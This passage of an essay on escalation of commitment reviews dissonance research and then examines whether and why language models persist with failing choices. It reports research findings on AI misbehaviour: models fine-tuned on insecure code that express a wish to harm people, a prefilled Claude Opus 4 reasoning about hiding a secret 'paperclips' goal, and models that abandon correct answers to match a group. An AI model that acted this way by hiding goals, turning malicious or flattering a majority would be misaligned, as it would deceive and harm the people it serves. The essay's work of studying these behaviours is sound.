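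Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The later choice still showed which items they preferred, but it could not have influenced their ratings. Even so, the ratings of the chosen and rejected items spread apart between the first rating and the second. Researchers can measure the effect of choosing by subtracting this spread from the one they find when people choose after the first rating and before the second.

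Other designs prevent the choice from revealing a preference, for example by having people choose blind, without knowing which item is which. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that preferences still spread apart in blind-choice studies. They also show that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, although part of it can be recovered. The album example does not depend on the theorem, so the flaw in the original design remains.

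Johansson (2013) studied choices between faces using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. Participants later chose the originally rejected faces more often and rated them higher. This is good evidence that believing one has chosen something can make it more appealing, because the participants had at first preferred the other face.

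In their 2021 meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the studies that avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Older free-choice experiments cannot show how large this effect is, because their results mix it with the statistical artefact.

### Retesting induced compliance

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of dissonance theory so far, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each condition and found a very large effect.

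At nearly all the laboratories, two groups wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, and told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other university policies for a committee to look into. Most students had rated their support for higher fees a week or more earlier. All of them rated it after writing, and then reported how they had felt while they wrote.

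| | For higher fees, free to refuse | For higher fees, instructed | Other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How uncomfortable they felt (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| How conflicted they felt (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

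Freedom of choice made no detectable difference to the students' opinions of higher fees. The students who could refuse did feel freer, so the experiment had varied their sense of choice as intended. The effect on opinion was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Two earlier meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments had estimated the average effect at 0.51 and 0.81.

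Arguing for higher fees in an essay raised students' support for them by about half a point on the nine-point scale, compared with writing about other policies (d = 0.26), but these students remained firmly opposed. Support also rose by almost half a point among students who had not argued for higher fees, so only about half of the rise among those who had came from writing the essay.

The negative result on choice is difficult to dismiss. Several of the laboratories had found the effect before, and the results did not vary significantly between laboratories. In their main analysis, Vaidis and colleagues kept participants who disobeyed the instructions, because dropping them tends to remove the people with the strongest opinions. When they excluded these participants, as earlier researchers usually had, choice still had no effect.

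It is less clear why writing the essay changed opinions. Dissonance theory can explain it if conflict between belief and action is enough without a feeling of free choice, which is close to Festinger's original version. The students may also have inferred their attitudes from what they wrote, as Bem proposed. Or they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Irving Janis and Bert King had found in the 1950s that people who improvised a speech changed their minds more than people who only listened to one.

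Vaidis and colleagues count the students' discomfort as evidence against self-perception, which doesn't involve discomfort. But people can feel uncomfortable while writing something without the discomfort changing their minds. If discomfort did change their minds, one might expect the most uncomfortable students to have shifted the most. Instead, in the group that was free to refuse, students who reported more discomfort supported higher fees less. This isn't conclusive, because they reported their discomfort after giving their opinion, and changing their opinion may already have relieved it.

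The replication also weakens the evidence from the older experiments that seemed to decide between Festinger and Bem. Zanna and Cooper tested whether a pill could strengthen or remove the effect of free choice, but Vaidis and colleagues failed to find that effect in a much larger study. They did not use a pill, so they have not directly refuted Zanna and Cooper's finding, but that finding came from groups of only about 20 people. Vaidis and colleagues also did not vary payment, so Festinger and Carlsmith's comparison of $1 with $20 remains untested on this scale.

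### What happened when the prophecy failed

Festinger's best-known evidence came from a field study of a doomsday group. In 1954, a Chicago-area woman named Dorothy Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group covertly, along with several paid observers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, the believers became more convinced and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided.

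In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which archivists had recently unsealed, and with magazines of the time. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, published the prediction in a magazine in September, and the researchers' notes describe him and others working hard to persuade visiting teenagers. The book reports that the group went from avoiding journalists to calling them, but Kelly suggests they may simply have wanted to tell their side of the story to newspapers that were mocking them.

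The researchers also influenced what they had come to observe. The group treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he pretended to be losing faith and asked Laughead for help. Laughead answered, "I've cut every bridge," and later in the same speech, "I can't afford to doubt." Because Laughead was trying to reassure him, these words are weaker evidence than they seem that he believed because of what he had already given up. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote down a new message, which explained that the group's goodness had prevented the flood.

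According to Kelly, the group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she does not defend the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false. That goes a little too far, since he accepts that members kept their beliefs for up to several days, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general, even though this prediction had failed.

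Even an accurate account of this group would have been weak evidence for the theory, because there was no comparison group and about a third of the members were researchers or their paid observers. The group's collapse doesn't refute the theory, since abandoning a belief also removes its conflict with the facts. But the story can no longer serve as an example of people believing more strongly after clear proof that they were wrong. Kelly lists later studies of other failed prophecies, including one of a Pentecostal group in 1962, that did not find the burst of recruitment either.

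### Which findings stand?

Careful testing has supported the findings that people come to like an option somewhat more because they chose it, and that they move slightly towards a position after writing arguments for it. Effort justification has some good experimental support, but nobody has tested it on the scale of the 2024 replication. The largest test of the claim that people change their minds more when they feel free to refuse did not support it, and no experiment has yet shown convincingly that discomfort causes the change.

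These findings make it plausible that self-justification contributes to escalation, but probably only modestly. Staw's students chose a division and wrote a justification for it, and each step could have raised their opinion of that division a little. But an effect the size of the one Vaidis and colleagues found is unlikely to explain the large difference Staw reported.

The replication results also change what would count as humanlike behaviour in a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted its stated views more when researchers told it that it could choose which essay to write. That fits the traditional account of dissonance better than it fits how the students in the replication behaved.

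## What in a language model could act like commitment?

Once an assistant has recommended plan A, it generates every later word from text that includes the recommendation. This makes persistence possible but does not explain it, since the same text could equally help the assistant find its mistake. Researchers have identified several processes that could favour persistence, but most of these researchers were trying to explain repetition or false statements, so applying their work to escalation involves some inference.

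### Treating its own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose a model learns from records of the expert's games that leave out what the expert knew. It will learn that whichever box a player opens contains the prize. When the model itself plays, it has to pick a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, though the correct probability is one half.

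The model's error is to condition on an action that it should treat as an intervention. Conditioning on an action means asking what the world is probably like, given that someone chose to do this, which makes sense if that person knew something. Treating the action as an intervention, written do(a), means learning nothing from the choice itself and only from what happens next. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows, the two calculations are:

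- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Only conditioning includes P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would take this action if θ were true.

A model can make the same mistake with its own words. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.55 and, when it samples its reply, asserts the claim. If it then treats the assertion as coming from an informed writer, who asserts the claim with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, its probability for the claim rises to (0.55 × 0.9) / (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2), or about 0.85. If it treats the assertion as its own random draw, its probability stays at 0.55, because the draw depended only on information the model already had.

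*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the model's context, where it looks like a statement by someone who knew, so the model may go on to treat Maxwell as the author. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that models' uncertainty rose when they made something up, but fell by half within one token.

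This process can even raise confidence in a choice that led to a bad result. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambler who imitates an expert at five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it conditions on the choice as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%, because the evidence from the choice outweighs the loss.

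In one of three simulated runs with conditioning, the imitator played a bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. In another, it mostly played a different bad machine. When it treated its choices as interventions instead, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs. The conditioning imitator behaves much like a person who escalates, even though it has no pride to protect and no dislike of waste.

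Conditioning on an earlier answer is sometimes correct. Suppose a model reasons for several minutes before asserting the claim, and the software then deletes the reasoning. If this kind of reasoning leads to the assertion 90% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the right probability for the claim is 0.85. The forgetful investor in *Mnemonomics* is in the same position. If the context doesn't show whether the earlier answer was a guess or the result of such reasoning, and both are equally likely, the right probability is about 0.70.

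Some statements also make themselves true. If an assistant writing a story names the butler as the murderer, then the butler is the murderer, and the assistant should stick to that. Ortega and colleagues point out that deciding how to treat an action requires knowing what causes what. The model in their prize game would be right to expect a prize in the box it opens if opening a box determined where the prize was.

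It is less clear how often assistants make the mistake in practice. Ortega and colleagues expect it to matter little when the rest of the context already reveals the hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model further on its own outputs would prevent the mistake, but that making the model larger would not, because the problem lies in the data. They prove this for a simplified setting and show an improvement in small models playing simple games. Reinforcement learning trains assistants on their own outputs, so they should be less prone to the mistake than models trained only to predict text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that earlier errors in the context led to more errors in ordinary models, but not in models that reason before answering.

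The human brain has a safeguard of this kind for movement. Ortega and colleagues note that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. This may be why people cannot tickle themselves. People seem to have no safeguard as reliable for their opinions, if Bem was right that they infer their attitudes from their own behaviour.

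Experimenters can measure how firmly a model sticks to a course of action by interrupting its reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a sentence naming a different action as correct shifted the model's choice less the later it appeared in the reasoning (correlation −0.44). This would happen if the model treated its own earlier sentences as evidence, but also if those sentences contained good arguments. To distinguish these explanations, the test needs a version in which the earlier reasoning is worthless.

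### Copying and stable errors

A model can also repeat itself without treating its words as evidence of anything. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated sentences up to 100 times and measured the probability that a model gave to each word of the next copy. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and more copies raised the probabilities further until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words. People rarely repeat sentences when they write. In a large collection of Wikipedia articles, about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

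*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in two speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often researchers inserted the word "purple" into the models' recent output, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

If an assistant has written "continue funding the project", copying makes that phrase more likely to recur, whatever the new figures are. Because copying preserves the words and not the decision, rewording the earlier recommendation should weaken this effect. Rewording should make no difference if the model is using the recommendation as evidence.

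A model's tendency to copy earlier text could also look like commitment to its own statements. Xu and colleagues found that repetition had a stronger effect on sentences to which the model had initially given a high probability. A model's own sentences tend to have a high probability, so it could repeat them more readily than an experimenter's, even without any information about who wrote them.

Identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had models continue the openings of 16,000 human sentences and collected the cases in which they fell into a loop. They then wrote new prompts that contained the looping phrase twice, so that the models would copy it. In the spontaneous loops, the model's confidence was high from the start. When the model copied, its confidence began low and rose with each repetition, and some of its internal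 components counteracted the repetition. Components involved in copying became fully active in the spontaneous loops only after about two repetitions, so copying may sustain a loop that began for another reason.

A model may seem committed to a failing approach because it has the same flawed preference each time it faces a decision. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model working on a competition maths problem. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, only to repeat the same mistake and reach the same contradiction several times. This looks like escalation, but the model may have no attachment to its earlier attempts.

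Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find their way through a network of paths. Five branches led from a junction, and only one reached the goal. The training examples contained random choices among the branches, but the trained model developed slight preferences. From one visit to the junction to the next, it ranked the same option first 80% of the time and the same option second 60% of the time. The model always took its first choice, so its second choice cannot have persisted because the model had taken it before.

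Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made a similar objection to Staw's experiment, arguing that people may keep funding a division because they still prefer it, not because they chose it earlier. Researchers can test this in both people and models by removing the earlier choice. If a model favours the same option in a new conversation, its preference does not depend on having chosen that option before.

Pipis and colleagues also found that a model can choose a useless but easy step over any useful one. In another version of the task, the training examples took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot identify the correct branch among the five gives each of them 14%. Returning to the start is then the most likely single step, so a model that always takes the most likely step keeps going back. An agent that repeats a routine check instead of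 trying a new approach might do so for the same reason.

Pipis and colleagues took the text that a small reasoning model had written just before it began to loop and gave it to the larger model that the small one had learned from. The larger model continued without getting stuck, so in this case the text alone did not force the loop. The result resembles the improvement that Staw, Barsade and Koput saw when new managers took over a bank's bad loans. But the larger model was also more capable, so its success does not show that the small one was committed to its own work.

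### Inferring who is speaking

Most texts have a single author, so a model predicts the rest of a text better if it can tell what sort of person is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this by training a model on 10,000 short documents by three kinds of imaginary author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, including any contradictions between them. The documents did not say who had written them, but Andreas could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through a document.

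This can turn a random start into a firm position. Suppose sets A and B are the same size and do not overlap. The first statement has a 50% chance of coming from A. If it does, the author cannot be someone who believes only B, and is twice as likely to believe only A as to believe both. The chance that the next statement also comes from A is then 83%, and after five A statements it is 98%, although the model has learned nothing about whether the statements in A are true. Andreas notes that a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each word it samples narrows down what its hypothetical author believes.

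This is the closest parallel to Bem's self-perception theory, but the parallel is an inference and has limits. A person who is unsure how much they enjoyed a task can still remember doing it, whereas a model has only its parameters and the transcript.

Inferring what kind of speaker made a statement also differs from treating the statement as evidence about the world. Suppose an assistant has predicted that a project will succeed. If it treats the prediction as evidence, its later forecasts for that project should be more optimistic. If it infers that the speaker is an optimist, its forecasts for unrelated projects should be more optimistic too.

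*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to modern assistants. It proposes that initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The evidence includes experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, as if the training had shown that the Assistant was malicious. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

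The pattern matches Bem's account of Festinger and Carlsmith's students. An explicit request explains the insecure code, much as the $20 payment explained the students' praise, so the code reveals little about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues instead compare the effect to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to be a bully.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar result for beliefs about oneself. The researchers trained models on the immediate reactions of someone who believes they are incapable. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, these models said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

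Those experiments changed the models' parameters, which a conversation normally does not do, but conversations can also change the character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested this with 20 imaginary users across four kinds of conversation. Marks and colleagues report that some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the models' internal state away from the Assistant and made their behaviour less typical of it. If the same process contributes to escalation, an assistant that has twice defended a failing plan would continue in the character of someone who defends such plans.

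Expectations about the speaker can also make a model avoid ambitious plans. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, two-thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that imitates random players who won will therefore usually start with a heart, although it would do better to choose three diamonds. Abandoning a failing plan may also help only if several good decisions follow. A model that expects mediocre decisions instead would then undervalue abandoning the plan.

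### Repeating human stories

A model could also persist because people in its training text do. Stories, news reports and business cases describe many people who refused to give up on something they had started. The training text also includes textbooks that advise readers to ignore sunk costs. A model may reproduce either pattern, depending on which the prompt resembles. *CogBias* (2026) cites a study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value.

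This explanation could cover almost every human cause of escalation. A model that has learned how people behave after a loss could take the risks that prospect theory describes without feeling the loss. It could also favour finishing a nearly complete aeroplane because people in stories usually finish theirs.

A model given a prompt about two divisions and $10m of research funding may also reproduce the result of Staw's famous experiment because it has learned about the study. Descriptions of the study and its results have been in print since 1976, and the title of *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of escalation in language models, echoes Staw's. To rule out this explanation, experimenters can keep the costs and odds but move the decision to an unfamiliar setting. They can also ask the model to predict what a typical manager would do, then compare the prediction with its own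 decision.

A made-up history can also lead a model to play a familiar character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and prefilled its response with the start of a private thought about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a well-known example of a misguided AI goal, then considered how to keep it secret. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. Similarly, after a prefill in which the model staked its reputation on a project, it may continue as a character who cares about that reputation.

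Imitation and speaker inference work together, because the inferred character determines which human patterns the model is likely to follow. An experiment can still separate their effects. If the model persists because it is repeating a familiar kind of story, disguising the story should weaken the persistence, even when the transcript implies the same speaker.

### What training rewards

Developers might also accidentally train assistants to persist. If people who rate replies prefer coherent ones, a reply that defends its opening sentence may score better than one that reverses it halfway through. The writers of post-training examples may also have deleted their false starts, leaving the model few corrections to learn from. Both ideas are plausible conjectures. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that training models to predict text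 rewards local coherence rather than logic. This is only weak support, because it concerns initial training rather than what raters reward.

There is better evidence that training examples can strengthen or weaken persistence. Pipis and colleagues found that one looping example per thousand was enough to make loops hard to escape. In those models, the probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. When the examples instead favoured untried branches, a model that always took its top choice never returned to a branch it had visited, and its success rate rose from 44% to 100%. Xu and colleagues also reduced repetition by training a model to assign a lower probability to each further copy of a sentence.

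Assistants sometimes correct themselves quickly. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model worked out in its hidden reasoning that this was true, began its reply with "No", and then reversed itself and apologised. They attribute the "No" to a bias in how the model answers simple arithmetic questions. The example shows that an early word need not determine the rest of a reply, but it does not show how often such reversals happen.

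Researchers can test the effect of post-training by comparing the same model before and after it. Each version would have to continue both its own transcripts and the other's, because a transcript written by one version is off-policy for the other. Otherwise, a preference for familiar wording could be mistaken for a stronger tendency to persist.

### Regret, reputation and resources

Some human causes of escalation depend on having something at stake, and these have no obvious counterpart in a model. People escalate less when they expect to regret a decision, but a chat model normally keeps nothing from a conversation except saved notes. A manager may lose a job over a cancelled project, whereas an assistant's mistakes mostly harm its user and developer. However, the assistant's training may have rewarded replies that made it look reliable.

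Agents can have budgets, and spending them limits what they can do next. But the money belongs to someone else, so wasting it doesn't make the agent poorer. The agent that kept revising its paper on detectors left most of its budget unspent, so it was evidently not trying to get value from the money it had been given.

Researchers disagree about whether models could have functional equivalents of regret or pride. A functional equivalent would be an internal state that arises in the same circumstances as the human emotion and has the same effects on behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. Marks and colleagues offer some support for the view that models could have such states. They report that assistants express frustration and distress even though, as far as they know, nobody trained Claude to do so. They also cite experiments that found internal representations of traits such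 as sycophancy. These representations were active when a model processed text about people with the trait, and strengthening them made the assistant show it too. They consider it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant as a character, but are more cautious about the network that produces it.

A sceptic can reply that the model is only predicting what a frustrated person would write. Marks and colleagues say that if developers did not shape a model's emotional expressions, it would probably just mimic those in the training text. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Andreas argues that language models sometimes have beliefs and goals, but only in the sense that a robot's planning software does. He does not consider the models humanlike in general.

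Behaviour alone will not show whether a language model has an internal state that acts like commitment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and reasoned worse when it did. The panic may have impaired its reasoning, or difficult situations may have caused both. Similarly, an assistant's statement that it regrets a recommendation does not show that anything like regret affects its decisions. To explain escalation, researchers would need to find an internal state that appears after a failed investment, and then show that suppressing it reduces further investment. The experiments that Marks and colleagues describe do not test this.

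### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these processes could operate in the same conversation, so an experiment should change one thing at a time. The pairings of human and model mechanisms are hypotheses, and the last column gives the result that would support each one over the alternatives.

| Human mechanism | Candidate counterpart in a model | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
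| Assuming there were good reasons for a past choice | Treating its own sampled words as evidence | Persistence falls when the model learns that its earlier answer was a random guess |
| Habit | Copying earlier text | Persistence falls when someone rewords the earlier answer without changing its meaning |
| Still preferring the original option | Stable preferences or errors in the parameters | The model favours the same option in a new conversation with no record of the choice |
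| Self-perception | Inferring what sort of speaker is speaking | The effect spreads to unrelated topics, and the model predicts the same behaviour from a stranger with the same history |
| Self-justification, dislike of waste or risk-taking after a loss | Repeating human patterns or known experiments | Persistence falls when the same costs and odds appear in an unfamiliar setting |
| Wanting to finish | Continuing towards a familiar ending | Persistence grows as the story nears its usual ending, even if the remaining cost stays the same |
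| Wanting to look consistent | Post-training that rewards coherence | Persistence is stronger after post-training, whichever version wrote the transcript |
| Regret, reputation or resources of one's own | None evident | Suppressing an internal state that follows failure reduces further investment |

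## Do language models keep funding failing projects?

The most direct way to test whether language models escalate is to give them the task that Staw gave his business students. In the experiments so far, models deciding alone have mostly moved money away from failing projects. They persist more when a prompt gives them the role of someone with a lot to lose, and some persist more when the context contains a long record of unsuccessful work.

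### Staw's experiment with a model in the student's place

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) report four studies of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, with 6,500 runs in total. The first study kept Staw's two divisions and his sums of money. In half of the 2,000 runs, the model chose which division would get the first $10m for research. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made that choice. In both cases, the model then read how the divisions had done over five years and split another $20m between them. The table shows the average amount it gave to the division that had received the first $10m.

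| Who made the first choice | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41m | $4.65m |
| A predecessor | $14.19m | $5.18m |

The students in Staw's experiment gave about $13m to a failing division they had chosen themselves and $9.4m to one they had inherited. O4-mini gave a failing division about $5m in both cases, and slightly less when it had chosen the division itself. In all four conditions it gave between $14m and $15.5m to whichever division was doing better. The division's recent results account for about 89% of the variation in its decisions.

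The half-million-dollar gap between chosen and inherited failures is hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues changed two things at once. When the model had made the first choice itself, they also told it that senior managers were watching it closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. They gave the new executive no such warning. The gap could come from having made the choice, from the threat to the job, or from both. In Fox and Staw's experiment with people, an insecure job increased commitment to a failing policy, so if the threat explains the gap, it had the opposite effect on the model.

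Barkett and colleagues call o4-mini's behaviour "rational divestment", which is generous, since nobody can tell from the figures which division would gain more from extra research. A model that favours whichever division did better recently would produce the same results. To show good judgment, o4-mini would also have to stay with a struggling division when that was the better investment, for example because its new product was nearly ready and already had orders.

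Some AI systems give up too easily. *Agon* (2026) reports that an automated research system would drop an idea after one negative experiment, although a bug in the code was the likelier explanation. A low escalation score could reflect the same tendency to quit too early.

### Advisers, pairs and a desperate executive

In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. The vice-president now proposed either putting the next $20m into the same division or moving it to the other one. The table shows how often the model supported the proposal, with 500 runs in each condition.

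| The vice-president's proposal | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% | 0% |
| Move the money to the other division | 85.8% | 12.6% |

These figures make little sense as they stand. In the first study, o4-mini put most of the money into the better-performing division. Here it apparently approved of leaving a successful division in 86% of runs but a failing one in only 13%. Perhaps the percentages show how often the model advised staying with the original division, whatever the vice-president wanted. That would explain the second row, but the 5.6% in the first row would then mean the model almost always advised abandoning a successful division.

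Barkett and colleagues do not explain the pattern. They also report that the model supported escalation in 520 of 2,000 runs (26%). But in 492 of those 520 runs, the vice-president had proposed moving money away from the original division, which is the opposite of escalation. Readers cannot rely on the study until someone explains this discrepancy. The model, o4-mini, never backed putting more money into a failing division, and this is the only result that means the same thing on either reading.

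In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. Every pair was responsible for the first choice, which had always failed. Of the 251 pairs of peers, 249 (99.2%) escalated, compared with 115 of the 249 pairs (46.2%) in which one copy was a vice-president and the other an assistant.

This is the most striking result of the four studies, but the published numbers conflict. Barkett and colleagues write that about 68 pairs in each group should have escalated if rank made no difference. But they count 364 escalating pairs in total, so the expected number is about 182 per group. Sixty-eight is half of 136, the number of pairs they count as not escalating. This may be an error in the text, or the analysis may have swapped the two categories, in which case peers hardly ever escalated.

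The allocations do not settle the question because the averages in the paper's table seem inconsistent. The consumer division received 46.2% of the money from the unequal pairs and 99.2% from the peers, but 48.7% overall. Two groups of almost equal size with those averages would give an overall figure of about 73%.

Even if the counts are right, the earlier investment may have had little effect on them. Peers have to agree, so if each model tends to accept its partner's first suggestion, a pair will settle on that suggestion whatever it is. Testing this would require pairs that inherited the failing choice instead of making it, and the study had none.

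The fourth study ran a single prompt 2,000 times. In it, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while another gained ground. His stock options depended on the declining division, and he was also getting divorced, paying for a child's college education, and worried about his job and reputation. The model had to divide $50m between the two divisions. On average it gave 68.95%, or about $34.5m, to the declining one.

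This is weaker evidence of escalation than it seems, because the model had made no earlier choice itself. It had only read that its character had one to defend. The prompt also described the character as a leader confronting sunk costs, which comes close to revealing what the study was about. And because the character's stock options depended on the declining division, investing in it might have been in his own interest, even if it was bad for the company.

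The study also lacks a suitable comparison. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, which a neutral executive would not necessarily choose. They needed to show o4-mini the same two divisions without the divorce, the stock options and the rest. The number of runs adds less certainty than it seems to, because so many answers were identical. At least a quarter of the runs gave the declining division exactly 64.61%, and at least another quarter gave it exactly 83.60%.

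The simplest explanation is that o4-mini followed the prompt and played a desperate executive convincingly. That would be a different problem from a model favoring its own earlier decisions, but it could still cause trouble in practice because companies often give AI agents detailed professional roles.

### Tests of many biases at once

Before these experiments, researchers had mostly tested models for escalation as one of many biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 200 management scenarios that GPT-4o helped write. Each test compared a model's answers to two nearly identical prompts and gave a score between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

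GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on whatever number came first. A model would score 0.12 if it answered 50% to the prompt designed to trigger the bias and 44% to the other. So GPT-4o escalated a little, but this was among its weaker biases.

Two other results from the same tests are evidence against persistence. When Malberg and colleagues tested the models for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the models on average leaned strongly towards change. They also leaned strongly towards change in the test of the disposition effect, so they did not show people's habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping shares that have fallen. Keeping a losing share is closely related to escalation.

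*CogBias* reused these tests on three models of similar age. It averaged the sunk-cost results with those for anchoring and other errors of judgment, so its scores don't isolate the effect of sunk costs.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic questions to models released between 2022 and 2024. None concerned sunk costs, but one tested the willingness to gamble over losses that prospect theory uses to explain escalation. It has two parts:

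- You have been given $1,000. Would you rather receive another $500 for certain, or take a 50% chance of another $1,000?
- You have been given $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000?

In both cases, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the safe option in both cases in every run.

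Three of the four largest models answered as prospect theory predicts people will. This doesn't show that they would escalate, because the question involves no earlier choice and no project to continue. The question also comes from a famous 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, so the models may have learned the usual answers along with it.

### When a model has read the experiment

A model that recognises a famous experiment might copy the original participants' choices or give the answer that textbooks recommend. Barkett and colleagues cannot rule out either possibility in their first study, because they kept so many details of Staw's experiment.

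Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, introduced a set of tests called PsyAgentBench to deal with this problem. Each experiment varies the prompt and the content. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, which Bose calls the named and blind conditions. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

A general tendency in a model should appear in all four combinations. If the effect appears only when the name is included, the model may be reproducing what it has learned such experiments are supposed to show. If it appears with the textbook content but not the invented content, the model has probably memorised that scenario.

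The clearest example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers followed the actors. Bose gave this task to gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. In the blind condition, it never followed the majority. When the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, it followed the majority in 83% of the critical trials. In some of these replies, it stated the right answer and then changed it to agree with the group.

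Without the blind condition, Bose could have mistaken that 83% for susceptibility to social pressure. Bose found a different problem in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by replacing the lines with strings of invented symbols. In the named condition, with an instruction to be warm and cooperative, this model followed the majority in 46% of trials with lines but 4% of trials with symbols.

Changing the content does not remove everything a model may have learned. Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B on framing, using choices between a safe option and a gamble much like the two questions about $1,000 and $2,000. The model showed almost no framing effect in the blind condition but a large one in the named condition, where the effect was larger for an invented scenario (0.79) than for the textbook one (0.62). Memory of the textbook scenario cannot explain the effect in the invented one, but the model could have learned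 how framing experiments are generally meant to turn out. The comparison used only one scenario of each kind.

Models in the named condition may only be responding to a suggestive word in the prompt, so this condition also doesn't show that they recognise experiments without help. Bose proposes giving an experiment the wrong name to test whether a model follows the label or the task itself.

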